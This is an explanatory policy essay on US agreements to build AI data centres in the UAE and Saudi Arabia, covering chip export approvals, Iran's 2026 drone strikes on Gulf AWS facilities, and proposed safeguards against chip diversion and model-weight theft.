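In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build large AI data centres. The main Emirati project, which involves the state-backed AI company G42, is a campus near Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Saudi Arabia set up its own company, Humain. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026) describes a preliminary agreement to send the UAE about 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.

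The US Commerce Department waited until November 2025 to approve 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain, enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). At that ratio, the full Emirati campus would need 1.75 million chips, or three and a half years of deliveries at the agreed rate. By July 2026, G42 had received only a first batch of unknown size.

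The US government attached security and reporting requirements to these approvals. Georgia Adamson of the think tank CSIS told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that many of the Emirati data centres barred Chinese nationals from entering, and that American cloud companies were operating about 80 percent of the computing capacity shipped to the UAE.

In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries that includes many NATO allies. Exporters still need a licence to send advanced AI chips there unless the recipient is on an approved list, according to the rule's text, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The list covers Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other state-owned Emirati companies do not qualify automatically.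 Just Security says the change gives the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology, which is roughly right. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), corrected press accounts that described the hardware as simply licence-free.

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

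Just Security's most serious objection is that the old licences limited Chinese companies' remote use of data centres in the UAE, and those limits lapsed with the licences. The July rule keeps general controls on who uses the chips and for what. If the remote-access rule of November 2026 is one of these controls, it also applies to G42 and replaces much of what lapsed. The July rule does not require protection of model weights.

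### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Iran's attacks in March 2026 showed that hosting in the Gulf carries physical risks. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge* for the Associated Press, reports that drones directly struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and that another drone damaged a third data centre in Bahrain when it landed nearby. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

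Around 60 AWS services in the region went down, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. eMarketer's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* lists outages at the ride-hailing service Careem, the payment apps Alaan and Hubpay, and several financial institutions, including Emirates NBD. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app also stopped working. Careem was fully operational again within two days of the first strike, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*.

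Amazon had planned for the loss of a building by dividing each of its regions into at least three availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or power cut should affect only one zone. The zones in a region are still within 100 kilometres of each other, close enough for wartime attacks to hit more than one. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the strikes took out two of the three Emirati zones at once, which defeated the usual backup plans.

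The usual planning fails here because it assumes that zones fail independently. If each of three zones has an independent 1 percent chance of being lost in a given year, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. If there is also a 2 percent chance of a war that disables the whole region, the risk is about 20,000 times as high, and a fourth zone nearby would barely reduce it.

The loss of a second zone in April took AWS's Bahrain region offline. On 15 September, AWS said it could not recover data held only in that region or in one of the Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It was still working on the other two Emirati zones.

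It is unclear whether a later attack hit Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain. On 21 July Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed it. Bahrain said it had intercepted the attack, and neither AWS nor American officials confirmed a hit, according to International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026). Amazon's status page can't be used to check the claim, because it had shown Bahrain as disrupted since March. Just Security reports the strike as fact, but this evidence isn't enough to establish that it happened.

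Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon because the company supports the US military. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the military uses AWS to run the unclassified version of Claude but hasn't disclosed whether the strikes affected its work. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for pressing Gulf states to host these sites as a "loyalty test" and then using them for military purposes. Bank customers and taxi passengers were also exposed to the risk because they relied on the same cloud provider as the military.

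In September, six people told Reuters that the UAE government was revising the 5-gigawatt project (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The government intends to replace the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026). Work on the original site continues. On 8 December, Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported that its first two buildings, with a capacity of 200 megawatts, were complete. The buildings are only now entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, so they are not yet in service.

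### Influence, energy and speed against the risks

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the political case for the Gulf agreements is that they tie the region's digital infrastructure to American technology, open markets for chips and cloud services, and attract Gulf money to American AI development. They also give the US government a chance to build its preferred rules into the systems. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that computing is "physical and sticky infrastructure", so customers rarely leave once they have it.

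This case depends on whether partners would otherwise choose Chinese suppliers. Huawei's cloud region in Riyadh gave Saudi buyers a ready alternative when American reviews caused delays, but War on the Rocks acknowledges that no large shift of customers to it has been documented. Huawei's chip shortage also limits what it can offer abroad. Washington therefore has the leverage to insist on safeguards for now, at least for clusters on the scale the Gulf wants. It has less leverage over small deployments, which need few chips and can run freely available Chinese models.

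Energy and speed were the other attractions. In parts of the United States a data centre can wait years for a grid connection, and some states are considering moratoriums on construction. An analysis in Just Security estimates that before the war the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than the two years typical in the United States. It also models a war that delays construction by six months, raises building costs other than computing equipment by 10 percent and requires insurance costing 0.5 percent of the investment each year. Under those assumptions the UAE becomes about four months slower than the United States, and its returns fall below American ones. A Gulf government might still build in the national interest, but a private investor has less reason to.

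Critics of the agreements worry about diversion as well as theft and attack. Egan thinks inspections and tracking can manage chip smuggling fairly well. She worries more about remote rental, because a Chinese company can rent through a shell company and never touch the hardware. Just Security adds that the July rule gives the UAE more influence over American AI policy and leaves the US government with less visibility into Gulf data centres, which may make weights harder to protect. It also points to financial ties between Trump's family and G42's royal owner, and warns that a future administration might reverse the decision.

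CSET shares part of this concern. Without effective oversight, it warns, the projects could become "technically American, but strategically unaligned".

### The host countries' own fears

War on the Rocks lists audits, logging and emergency cut-offs among the benefits of American-backed clouds, and says these arrangements give Washington "real veto power". A ministry in Abu Dhabi could consider the same features risks, because foreign auditors might see records of what its officials ask, and a foreign government could shut down a model that Emirati hospitals use. G42's approval has an expiry date, which shows that the dependence is real.

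The usual answer is sovereign inference, in which a state runs models on hardware it controls, under its own laws and with its own staff. If the state holds the weights, nobody can withdraw the model. Chips already in the country also keep working. Adamson raised this as a danger for the United States, which cannot easily get exported chips back, but it protects the host. Access to a model that an American company serves from its own cluster can end in minutes, whereas a state with its own weights and chips would lose capability gradually, as chips failed and updates stopped arriving.

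Sovereign inference limits a state to models whose owners will hand over the weights, which may rule out the best ones. A small country also saves less through batching. The state still depends on a foreign chip maker's firmware, and hosting everything domestically makes it more vulnerable to attack. Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* (2026) argues that Gulf plans for sovereign clouds rely on physical systems that geopolitical risk planning has largely left out.

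A state can also spread its dependence across several countries. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has put more money into a data centre near Paris anchored by the French developer Mistral. According to Just Security, this suggests that the Emiratis want options outside the American and Chinese systems.

### How well the proposed conditions would work

**Weights only in enclaves.** War on the Rocks proposes that developers keep the strongest models' weights in hardware enclaves, with independent attestation and a log of every access. This would stop a local administrator from copying weights remotely. It would protect much less against the host state, which can send someone into the building to carry out an attack like DDRop, so the developer would also need its own guards or inspectors on site. Enclaves could also reassure the host if its experts can check the code and confirm that the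 American operator cannot read the host's prompts.

**Chip location checks.** Hussain suggests making trackers a formal part of the agreement with the UAE. A tracker in a shipment follows the box, so it is of little use once somebody unpacks the chips. A trusted server can instead check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. If a server in Abu Dhabi gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. That rules out China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. The check fails if a smuggler extracts the signing key and leaves it behind on another machine. It also doesn't prevent remote rental or theft of weights, because the chip stays where it should be in both cases.

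Auditors can count chips and check customer records for shell companies. Egan warns that such checks must go beyond paperwork and become harder to enforce once another country runs them. War on the Rocks proposes backing them with "snapback" clauses that automatically reduce a partner's computing quota after a violation. These clauses work best while the partner is still waiting for chips, which is a reason to deliver in stages. If the logs contain prompts, audits also create the surveillance that hosts fear. Records of who rented how much capacity would reveal many disguised customers without exposing their prompts.

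American companies could run their part of a campus as a separate zone, with their own staff, networks and keys, so that a break-in at G42's part would not reach their weights. The two parts would still share a power supply and a government, and a missile could hit both. Dispersing the sites, as the UAE now plans, reduces the loss from any one strike but gives the operator more places to guard against theft.

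**Hosting the strongest models only in the United States** is the surest protection against theft abroad, because there would be no copies there to steal. Foreign users would wait about a tenth of a second longer for a response, which would hardly matter for the long, difficult tasks that need such a model. But they would depend more on American law and undersea cables, and customers who are not allowed to send data abroad could not use the model. A developer could relax the rule by hosting each model abroad once a stronger one had replaced it, if the older model would no longer be dangerous if stolen.

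**Spare capacity elsewhere.** If a company has n equal regions and wants to survive the loss of one, it can use at most

(n − 1) ÷ n

of its total capacity. With ten regions that is 90 percent, and surviving the loss of two, as in the Gulf, lowers it to 80 percent. Few operators will leave a fifth of their accelerators idle. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, complained in Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, about how scarce inference capacity already is. Operators could instead fill the reserve with research jobs that they can stop at short notice.

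Inference is easier to move than most cloud services because other regions already hold the model's weights and each request leaves little stored data. The customer's documents are harder to replace. AWS said most of its Gulf customers recovered in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. A bank whose regulator forbids it to store records abroad needs an exemption before an attack, because the attack may leave no records to copy.
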